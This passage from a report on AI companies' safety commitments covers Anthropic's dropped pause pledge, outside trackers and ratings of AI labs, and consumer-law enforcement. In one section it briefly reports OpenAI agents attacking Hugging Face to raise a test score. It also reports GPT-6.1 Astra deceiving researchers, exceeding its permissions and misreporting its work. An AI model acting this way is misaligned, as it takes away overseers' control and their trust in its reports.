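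Any rule that a company applies to itself has this problem, and the tests of biological knowledge show how much room for judgement there was. But the problem is at least as good an argument for having someone else decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic replied in version 3.0 that no well-established organisations existed to review risk reports in this way. It promised to work towards regular outside review, but required it only for highly capable models whose public reports leave out important information.

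### Was it ever a constraint?

Critics reply that a promise was never a constraint if the company revises it once it starts to limit what the company can do. On this view, the 2023 text omitted the most important condition, that Anthropic's leaders would still have to think a pause was a good idea when the time came. They would have paused without a pledge if they thought so, and would otherwise change the policy.

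The timing supports the critics, because Anthropic removed the pledge when it could see that it might soon have to keep it. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while less careful companies continued, "has not yet arisen". But Karnofsky reported that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without pausing or slowing down almost as much.

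As Anthropic's defenders point out, the company had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and the second version contained the exception for careless competitors. But few readers would have expected an amendment to remove the main promise. In the first version, Anthropic said it expected its level 3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints". Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting the impression that the pledge was binding.

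Still, calling the policy "never a constraint" goes too far. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and Karnofsky, a critic of the old version, agrees that the company would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something like it. The policy worked as a deadline for safeguards that Anthropic was able to build. Nobody knows whether it would have stopped the company if it had been unable to build them, because Anthropic withdrew the pledge before that could happen.

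### When an amendment is fair

Anthropic technically broke no rule, because the 2023 policy included a procedure for changing it and the company followed that procedure. Its board and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, unanimously approved version 3.0, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The company published the new text with its reasons.

But a right to amend can't cover every change, or the promise would mean only that Anthropic will pause unless it decides otherwise. An amendment that serves the original purpose better, such as replacing a bad test, is easier to accept than one that removes the purpose. Anthropic had told the public and a government that it would stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough, and it no longer promises that. The pledge counts as withdrawn, and it is fair to call it broken, though Anthropic behaved much better than companies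 that let a promise lapse without saying so.

A fair amendment requires both reasons and time for people who relied on the pledge to respond. Anthropic gave them no time, because version 3.0 took effect on the day it was announced. Karnofsky had been arguing for the change inside the company since February 2025, so Anthropic had a year in which it could have published a draft. He considered the change urgent because the old rules were distorting the company's safety work every day. But after such a long internal debate, waiting another three months would have done little harm, and employees, customers and legislators could have objected before the decision was final.

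Anthropic stood to gain commercially from dropping the pledge, and its own executives and directors made the decision after consulting the trust. A fairer procedure would let the trust veto any amendment that weakens a commitment and require the trust to publish its opinion. The company could also apply the old rules to any model already in training, so that it couldn't change a threshold just because a model was about to cross it.

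Williams and Freund defend the amendment by arguing that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which by its own reasoning would have left the field to less careful companies. Or it could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have encouraged it to play down the danger it was adding. They thought it better for Anthropic to openly drop a promise it would probably not have kept. Their argument is persuasive about what Anthropic should have done in 2026, but it also implies that the company should not have made the promise so confidently in 2023.

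Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists amendments on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. That makes five versions in less than five months, after four in the previous 29 months. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes so fast, but anyone relying on a clause has to keep checking that it is still there.

### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

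Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back models later in 2026. In July, Sam Altman said a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it was worse than its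 predecessor at staying within what users had authorised and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a product for safety reasons. OpenAI does not appear to have been following a published rule that a new model must be at least as honest as the last one. But the cancellation was a smaller sacrifice than the pause Anthropic had once promised, because OpenAI had other new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. An agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work is also bad for business, since customers would have to check everything it did. The decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous to the public but reliable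 for paying customers.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety-related projects.

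The delay Anthropic announced in November looks a lot like what it promised in 2023 and stopped promising in February. It judged its safeguards inadequate for the next model and waited, although its competitors hadn't agreed to do the same. But the delay does not show that Anthropic kept the old pledge. In 2023 the company set out its tests and safeguards in advance, so that outsiders could tell when it had to stop. In November it announced the higher standard and the delay after deciding on both.

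Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both can be right, because Amodei was describing how much the delay would set Anthropic back, while the forecasters were estimating its benefit to everyone else. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of reaching a dangerous capability first, and the next company is two weeks behind, a six-week delay postpones the capability by 14 days in a third of cases and not at all in the rest, or less than five days on average. Anthropic cited the same problem of competition when it dropped its pledge. The company may also use the time to make its own model safer, which the forecasters' figure doesn't measure.

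Amodei has also changed his mind about slowing down. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He reached this view only months after Anthropic gave up its formal commitment to pause.

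A company that pauses voluntarily decides when, for how long and why. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this criticism after an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, telling Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, noting that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has partly addressed verification by letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. They could check whether it waits until January and what it does with the time.

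In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still regards pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that he believes AI can be built safely, and he adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a new conditional pledge, but it is much weaker than the 2023 pledge because its only condition is what Anthropic believes.

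## How outsiders track promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had five versions in less than five months in 2026. Few customers or legislators have time to follow such changes, so researchers, campaigners and a few small companies keep records for them. Some score the documents that companies publish. Others ask experts for grades, save copies of policy pages or test the products. The same company can look very different from one record to another.

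### Thirty questions about eight commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive check of the White House commitments. They used 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a quoted passage from the text, with two to seven indicators for each of the eight commitments. One of the four for the commitment on societal risks, for example, is whether the company takes steps to protect children. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

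Each score was based only on documents in which the company itself described what it had done. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count, so that each company controlled its own score. A company received 1 if the documents found by 31 December 2024 were sufficient evidence, and 0 otherwise.

Two of the researchers scored every combination separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. They call this substantial agreement, but it is less impressive than it sounds. If each of them answered yes about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on half of the scores by chance:

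0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50

So they achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance. The whole team then discussed the 117 disagreements and settled each one.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 4 points, or 13%.

| Commitment | Average | OpenAI | Apple |
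|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 14% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 50% |
| Sharing information | 53% | 100% | 25% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% | 0% |

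The last row has two averages because Wang and colleagues give 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir. Wang and colleagues list it among eleven companies that scored zero on protecting weights, but give it full marks in their table of scores. The commitment has the lowest average either way.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. These are almost the same comparison, because the July signatories were the Forum's six members plus Inflection. Large companies also tend to publish more, so the scores can't show whether the Forum's members did more or just published more about what they did.

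### Why a zero may mean silence

Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that guarded its weights very well but told nobody how could therefore score 0, the same as one that left them unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that security staff have reason to say little, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

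A score of 1 can also mislead. Fourteen companies received a full score for marking AI-made audio and images, but many of them got it because they had no model that produces either, so the commitment did not apply. Among the eight companies with such models, the average was 84%, compared with 92% overall. OpenAI received the point for tools that check whether content came from its systems, although only approved testers could use its image detector at the end of 2024. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though, as the researchers note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

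The 53% is therefore the share of indicators for which the researchers found adequate documents, and the share of promises the companies kept could be higher or lower. The figure also doesn't measure what the commitments changed. For instance, every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies want to advertise those anyway.

The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, stating what they did about each one. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments beside its actions. Such a page is only the company's own account, but it gives outsiders specific claims to check.

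The researchers, who worked at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, released every score with its justification so that anyone could extend the study. Their evidence stops at the end of 2024.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes twice a year, covers safety practices in general. For the July 2026 edition, FLI staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains such as risk assessment and governance. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they used press reports. They also sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the domains they knew about. FLI averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

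| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points, though FLI gives the company a C+ in one passage.

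Most of the indicators concern good practice, whether or not a company promised it, so readers can't use the Index to check whether a company kept a particular promise. A company that promised little but did a fair amount could outscore one that fell slightly short of much larger promises. The experts did criticise Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause, but Anthropic still came first, although its pledge had been the best known.

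Critics of the Index usually object that FLI is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of the experts share its concerns. In FLI's announcement of the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), FLI president Max Tegmark complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants". Two months later, FLI launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation.

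Two indicators even reward cooperation with FLI itself. One is for completing its survey, and the other is for endorsing an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which FLI lists among its own projects. They are two of the ten indicators in one of the six domains. If the experts weighted all ten equally, these two would determine about 3% of the total:

1/6 × 2/10 ≈ 0.033

That is far too little to explain why xAI's score was only a quarter of Anthropic's. A worried panel might also grade every company severely, but this would lower all the scores without changing their order much, so the ranking is more reliable than the letter grades.

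Mistral's objection affects the ranking itself. The company releases its models' weights so that customers can add their own safeguards, and it told Axios that the Index penalises this approach. The objection is fair for some indicators. For example, a developer that releases its weights can hardly stop customers from removing safeguards through further training. But releasing weights doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

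Readers also can't see how much the experts agreed, because FLI keeps their individual grades confidential. A C could mean that every expert chose C, or that some chose A and others F. FLI concedes that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. He has an interest in making that claim, though it is plausible, since more than half of the companies now answer the survey.

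### Counting safety frameworks

The promise to publish a safety framework is simpler to check, but outsiders still disagree about how many companies kept it. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had criticised xAI's draft, graded the 16 original signatories in its Seoul Tracker. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten had failed to fulfil every component of the promise. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The tracker also appears in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The tracker's February 2025 grades show who met the deadline, but they are a poor guide to where companies stand now. For example, xAI finished its framework six months later.

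METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the published frameworks and names six signatories that have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It lists IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM has only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers on-device AI. In total, 14 of the 20 signatories (70%) published a framework if both documents count, or 12 (60%) if neither does. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts neither and says that eight companies failed to honour their commitment.

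In its survey of the twelve frameworks, METR checked for nine elements. All twelve companies describe how they will hold themselves accountable, but only seven say they will try to bring out a model's full abilities when they test it. METR compares what companies wrote and does not check whether they did it. The survey, from December 2025, is also out of date on an important point. It counts Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting development, based on a version of the policy that Anthropic replaced two months later. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and offers to help companies with them, so it has some stake in the frameworks' reputation, though it says that listing a document is not an endorsement.

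*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, partly adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores reflect the quality of each framework, so a company with a good one could score well even if it didn't follow it.

### Two logs of what companies did

Midas also runs Watchtower, a log of changes to AI companies' safety policies and of apparent violations. Gallagher describes one entry about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Midas, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not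 appear to meet the required standard.

OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. A careful reader can find a discrepancy like this, but nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the dispute before the release.

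According to its homepage, The Midas Project is a nonprofit that depends on public donations, and most of its campaign participants are unpaid. It also presses companies to change their behavior, which gives it a reason to look for failures. Watchtower was still documenting new cases in early 2026.

AI Lab Watch was even smaller. Zach Stein-Perlman ran it alone and described it as "unincorporated, unfunded" in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. The site scored companies on what they ought to do to prevent catastrophes. No company scored above 5% for preparing to protect its model weights, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft 67% on the same subject. The two scores can both be right because Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had documented certain security practices, while Stein-Perlman asked whether it was preparing to withstand the most capable hackers in the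 world.

Stein-Perlman told readers, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." When a reader asked in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* why the site then had so many numbers, Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing. That is fair if readers click through to the evidence, but a percentage is easier to repeat than the explanation behind it. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. FLI still used the site's list of safety research for the July 2026 Index, but had to add newer papers itself.

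### Saved pages and repeated tests

Companies often edit web pages without announcing it, so some services automatically download pages at regular intervals, compare the text with the previous copy and store any differences. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* collection has done this twice a day since 11 November 2025 for 56 documents from 12 AI services, so it can date a change to within about 12 hours.

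ConductAtlas is a commercial alternative. In August 2026, its *Recent policy changes* (2026) listed 345 changes to documents from 352 companies and other organisations, and said that most platforms do not announce such changes, though the company has an interest in saying this because it sells alerts about them. Subscriptions cost $19 or $249 a month, according to its *AI Training Rights Tracker*, but anyone can browse the record for free. The record covers 59 AI platforms, and ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* was still adding changes in autumn 2026. ConductAtlas rated one change "high" even though its summary begins with a new company name in xAI's terms of service, so someone still has to read the entries and decide which matter.

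These services mainly cover terms of use and policies. OpenAI announced Media Manager in a blog post, so a service that saved only the company's terms would have missed the promise. No service can recover a page that disappeared before the service started saving copies.

Companies can also change a product without editing any page. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly tests models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and records what they refuse to write about. The researchers found that it could detect changes in company policy, including unannounced ones. Outsiders could use the same approach to check weekly whether a promised feature has appeared.

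### Reporters and former staff

Reporters who had talked to insiders or seen internal documents revealed how much computing power OpenAI gave its Superalignment team, and that the company had a working text watermark it did not release. Saved pages and product tests would not have revealed either fact. FLI acknowledges that investigative journalism was important to its evidence. Wang and colleagues left such reports out for reasons of fairness, so they could miss a company's failure to do what it had said in writing.

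Former employees sometimes say publicly what a company is unlikely to announce itself. In September 2024, Harris, who had helped lead Meta's work against election interference and on ethical AI, told a US Senate committee that "today, those teams do not exist" (Harris, 2024). Harris was campaigning for binding regulation by then, which is a reason to look for confirmation, but not to dismiss a factual statement that Meta could easily have corrected.

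Insiders can disagree too. *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform* states flatly that OpenAI failed to give its Superalignment team the promised share of computing power. But a commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* had heard other OpenAI employees complain that the team had too much. Both could be true, since a team can have more than its colleagues and still get far less than promised. Second-hand remarks like the commenter's can't settle the question.

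Silence from employees is weak evidence that a company is keeping its promises. FLI's July edition found that only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Its experts also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

| Record | Who runs it | Latest known update | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House study by Wang and colleagues | University researchers | Evidence to December 2024 | Work that companies did not document |
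| AI Safety Index | FLI, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation | July 2026 | Whether a company kept a particular promise |
| Seoul Tracker | Midas, with donations and volunteers | Grades from February 2025 | Later frameworks |
| Watchtower | Midas | 2026 | Promises that companies kept |
| AI Lab Watch | One person, unfunded at launch | September 2025 | Everything since then |
| Framework survey | METR, a nonprofit | December 2025 | Whether companies follow their frameworks |
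| GenAI EU | Open Terms Archive | Twice a day | Blog posts and interviews |
| Policy changes | ConductAtlas, with subscriptions | Daily | Changes to products |

### A ledger that anyone can keep

A parent, journalist or customer who cares about a few promises can track them in a spreadsheet. The method below borrows from all these groups.

1. Save the exact words. Copy the whole announcement and also store it in a public web archive, because a company can dispute a private copy. Meta edited the page on which it had announced its parental controls at least twice.
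2. Record who made the promise, when, for whom and by what deadline, along with any hedge.
3. Decide what will count as delivery before looking for it. Someone who decides afterwards can easily accept a weak substitute from a company they like, or reject a decent product from one they don't. If possible, ask a second person to judge the evidence separately.
4. Test the feature. Write down the date, country, type of account and each step. One failed attempt during a gradual release proves little, so try again after a few weeks.
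5. Ask the company. Send a precise question with a date for the reply, and record the answer or the lack of one. One question may not be enough, as Midas found when it asked Google about Deep Think.
6. Date every status check. Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI had not published a breakdown of the risks of its GPT-4o model, then added five days later that the company had released a system card with most of what was missing. Without the dates, one of those statements would look like a mistake.
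7. Add new entries without deleting old ones. If a company changes a deadline, keep both, since the difference between them is part of the record.

The table shows this method applied to three of OpenAI's promises.

| Field | Media Manager | Parental controls | 20% of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 May 2024 | 2 September 2025 | 5 July 2023 |
| Deadline | "By 2025", later "early 2025" | 2 October 2025 | July 2027 |
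| Scope | Works in four media, for any owner | Linked accounts for parents of users aged 13 and over | Computing power secured by July 2023, for aligning superintelligent AI |
| Hedge | "Our goal is", for the date only | None | None |
| What counts as delivery | An owner can register a work and OpenAI keeps copies of it out of training | Every listed control works on a test account | OpenAI publishes a figure that an outsider has checked |
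| Evidence | No release, new date or cancellation | Released 29 September 2025 without the chat history switch | Insiders' accounts of one team, and no company figures |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | Silent | Kept in part | Unverifiable |
| Next step | Ask OpenAI whether it has cancelled the tool | Test whether the switch now exists | Ask for the percentage used so far |

The status of the parental controls depends on the third step. Someone who had decided to count the main controls as delivery would write "kept on time", so a "kept in part" entry should include how small the gap is.

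### How the counting rule changes the result

Even with only three entries, the share of promises kept depends heavily on how they are counted. By the strict test, OpenAI kept none. If the parental controls count as kept, it kept one in three. Excluding the promise that nobody can verify raises that to one in two.

A larger invented example shows the same effect. Suppose a company made 20 promises. It kept 6 on time, 4 late and 3 in part, and it broke 3. Outsiders cannot verify the other 4.

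| Rule | Calculation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Count only promises kept on time | 6 / 20 | 30% |
| Count late ones too | 10 / 20 | 50% |
| Also give half credit for partial delivery | 11.5 / 20 | 58% |
| Count on-time and late ones, leave out unverifiable ones | 10 / 16 | 63% |
| Count partial ones as kept too, leave out unverifiable ones | 13 / 16 | 81% |

The company could advertise 81% and a critic could publish 30%, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly. Leaving out unverifiable promises is especially bad because it rewards vagueness. If the company had worded its three broken promises so that nobody could check them, the fourth rule would give 10 out of 13, or 77%, instead of 63%. Reporting a range is better. In this example, the company kept between 10 and 14 of its 20 promises, on time or late, depending on what happened to the four nobody can check.

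Trackers should exclude promises that are not yet due, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power, from the calculation and list them separately.

The result also depends on what counts as one promise. OpenAI's parental controls could count as one promise or half a dozen. Wang and colleagues used seven indicators for public reporting but only two for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, so reporting had more influence on the overall scores. Giving each of the eight commitments equal weight would lower the average from 53% to 49% and move Microsoft ahead of Google, 74% to 72%.

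### Why a list of broken promises gives no rate

Media Manager and Anthropic's pledge to pause are well known because they went wrong. A list of such cases can show that companies break promises, and sometimes how, but not how often. Calculating the rate would also require the total number of promises the companies made.

A company that makes 100 promises and breaks 10 has broken 10% of them, while one that makes 10 and breaks 5 has broken half. A list of broken promises makes the first company look twice as bad because it doesn't show how many promises each made.

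Adding some kept promises to the list doesn't solve the problem, because people notice failures more readily. Imagine 100 promises, of which companies broke 20. A tracker hears about 90% of the broken ones but only 30% of the others:

broken promises in the tracker: 20 × 0.9 = 18

kept promises in the tracker: 80 × 0.3 = 24

apparent failure rate: 18 / (18 + 24) ≈ 43%

The true rate is 20%, so the tracker's rate would be more than twice as high even though every entry was accurate. Watchtower and the OpenAI Files, a Midas collection of reports and insider accounts about the company, have no denominator, so they are useful for investigating particular cases but can't support a claim that companies break most of their promises. The White House study and the Seoul counts do have one, because the researchers started from a fixed list of companies and commitments. But their rates apply only to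 promises governments requested, which may differ from those companies make on their own.

A list of failures can also unfairly favor companies that promise less, since one that never set a limit like xAI's would not appear on it. A tracker can reduce this unfairness by listing the safeguards users might expect and marking whether each company has delivered each one, only promised it or never promised it.

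To measure how often developers break promises, someone would have to collect the promises before knowing how they turned out. For example, a tracker could read everything OpenAI published in the first three months of 2027, write down every promise, and check each one a year after it was due. This would take far more work than collecting scandals, and many entries would be dull.

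## What the law can enforce

A tracker can record that a company missed a date, but often nobody can penalize the company for it. A public announcement is rarely a contract, because the people who hear it give nothing in return. To enforce a promise, someone usually has to show that the company deceived people when it made the promise, or find a law that makes the promise binding.

| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | What the company risks |
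|---|---|---|---|
| US federal consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A misleading claim that matters to consumers | An order, sometimes refunds, and fines for breaking the order |
| State consumer law | State attorneys general and, in many states, customers | Much the same, though customers usually also have to show a loss | Fines for each violation, refunds, court orders |
| Investor law | Shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A false or misleading statement important to investors, and usually intent or recklessness | Damages to shareholders, or SEC fines |
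| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | The company did not publish or follow its own safety framework, or made false statements about it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The state attorney general | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission | A breach of the duties for general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

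### The test for deception

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was actually deceived. It presumes that express claims are material, and generally presumes the same of claims about health or safety. Its examples of deceptive practices include "failure to perform promised services".

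Several FTC rules fit announcements of safeguards well. A company is liable for a claim that reasonable people could understand in two ways if one of them is false. Accurate text may also fail to correct a misleading headline. Meta took that risk in October 2025 with the opening summary of its post on parental controls for AI characters.

The FTC is more reluctant to bring cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat customers. The economic defence of early announcements also assumes that lying loses customers. That assumption hardly applies to an alert about self-harm, because most parents will never see one in operation.

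Statements about future plans are harder to challenge, since a prediction isn't a lie just because it turns out wrong. But announcing a plan implies that the company intends to carry it out and has some basis for thinking it can. The FTC's closest rule covers opinions, and lets the agency act if the speaker doesn't honestly hold the opinion or misrepresents its basis. An investigator therefore needs to find out from staffing plans, schedules and engineers' warnings what the company knew on the day of the announcement.

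OpenAI's statement that "our goal is to have the tool in place by 2025" would be hard to challenge, because the FTC would have to prove that OpenAI had no such goal or no basis for the date. The former employee who could not remember anyone working on Media Manager would be a useful witness, but that memory doesn't establish what executives intended in May 2024. OpenAI's unhedged statement that it was building the tool would be easier to challenge, because it was false when OpenAI made it if nobody was building anything. Even then, the FTC would have to show that the claim affected consumers' choices, and most of the creators concerned were not buying anything from OpenAI. OpenAI's letter to the Copyright Office was firmer, but it was addressed to officials, whom consumer law does not protect.

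Sam Altman's promise to launch an adult mode in December 2025 was a firm, dated plan made to paying ChatGPT users. Someone could have kept a subscription to wait for it, so materiality would be easy to show. OpenAI also seems to have meant it, since it worked on the feature and set a new date after missing the first. Its basis for the December date was weaker, because age prediction was not ready. That alone would probably not be enough for a court, but internal messages showing that staff had told Altman December was impossible would strengthen the case.

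The FTC has mostly pursued claims about what a product already does. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) counts more than a dozen AI-related actions the agency has brought or resolved since late 2024. Workado, for example, advertised a detector of AI text as over 98% accurate, but it scored 53% in testing. An earlier case, against NGL Labs, involved a claim closer to the safeguards that AI developers promise. The company said its automated filters kept harmful content out of an anonymous messaging app marketed to children. In 2024 it agreed to pay $5 million and to keep under-18s off the app. The FTC has also reversed itself once, setting aside its order against the AI writing tool Rytr in December 2025.

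The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. State attorneys general can often ask for fines immediately. California's consumer law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted 100,000 misled customers as 100,000 violations, the maximum fine would be $250 million.

The states are also more active against AI developers now. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is setting up an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a group of states had asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint*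 (2026) begins by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls, which it contradicts with the words "Not so" in its first numbered paragraph.

### Apple's delayed Siri

The best-developed American case about an undelivered AI feature concerns Siri, Apple's voice assistant. In June 2024, Apple announced a version that would understand a user's personal context, see what was on the screen and act across several apps. It advertised these abilities with the iPhone 16, but had to postpone them.

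The advertising industry's own reviewers acted first. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025) describes a web page where Apple listed AI features under the words "Available Now", though it released many of them only in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. The reviewers found that the claim was unsupported when Apple first made it, and that footnotes did not correct it. They did not rule on the new Siri, because Apple told them it would be late and permanently withdrew the video showing it.

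This kind of review is voluntary and carries no fine. Apple disagreed with the findings but followed the recommendations. Loeb & Loeb notes that customers suing Apple also quoted the findings in an amended complaint.

The first of those customers had sued on 19 March 2025, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *Settlement Agreement* (2026). They argued that they had paid more for their phones because of features that did not exist. Their lawyers commissioned a survey, which attributed 5.5% of the price to the advertised Siri. With an average price of about $1,110 and 37 million phones, the alleged loss was:

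per phone: 0.055 × $1,110 ≈ $61

in total: $61 × 37 million ≈ $2.26 billion

In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million, about 11% of that sum, without admitting wrongdoing. Split among all the phones, this would be less than $7 each. The agreement provides for $25 per phone, or up to $95 if few people file claims. The money can cover even the $25 payments only if most buyers don't file. If lawyers' fees and costs took a quarter of it, the rest would pay $25 on 7.5 million phones, about one in five.

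Some of the plaintiffs objected that the settlement treated buyers alike even though their claims were very different. The judge rejected this because the promised features were worth the same on every eligible phone, and gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Apple's customers will receive nothing before the final hearing on 29 September 2027, three years after the iPhone 16 came out.

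No court decided whether Apple had deceived anyone, and the order prevents other plaintiffs from using the settlement as evidence that it did. The case therefore indicates what such a claim may cost, but it is not a binding precedent. It also left untested Apple's most interesting defence, that customers have no loss once Apple delivers the missing feature in a free update. Apple cited a 2013 case in which Hewlett-Packard had done so. This argument is fairly convincing for someone who keeps a phone for five years, but not for someone who replaces it before the update arrives. PYMNTS's *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Claims It Misled Investors* reported in February 2026 that Apple was likely to move some of the features to May and September, up to two years after the iPhone 16 went on sale.

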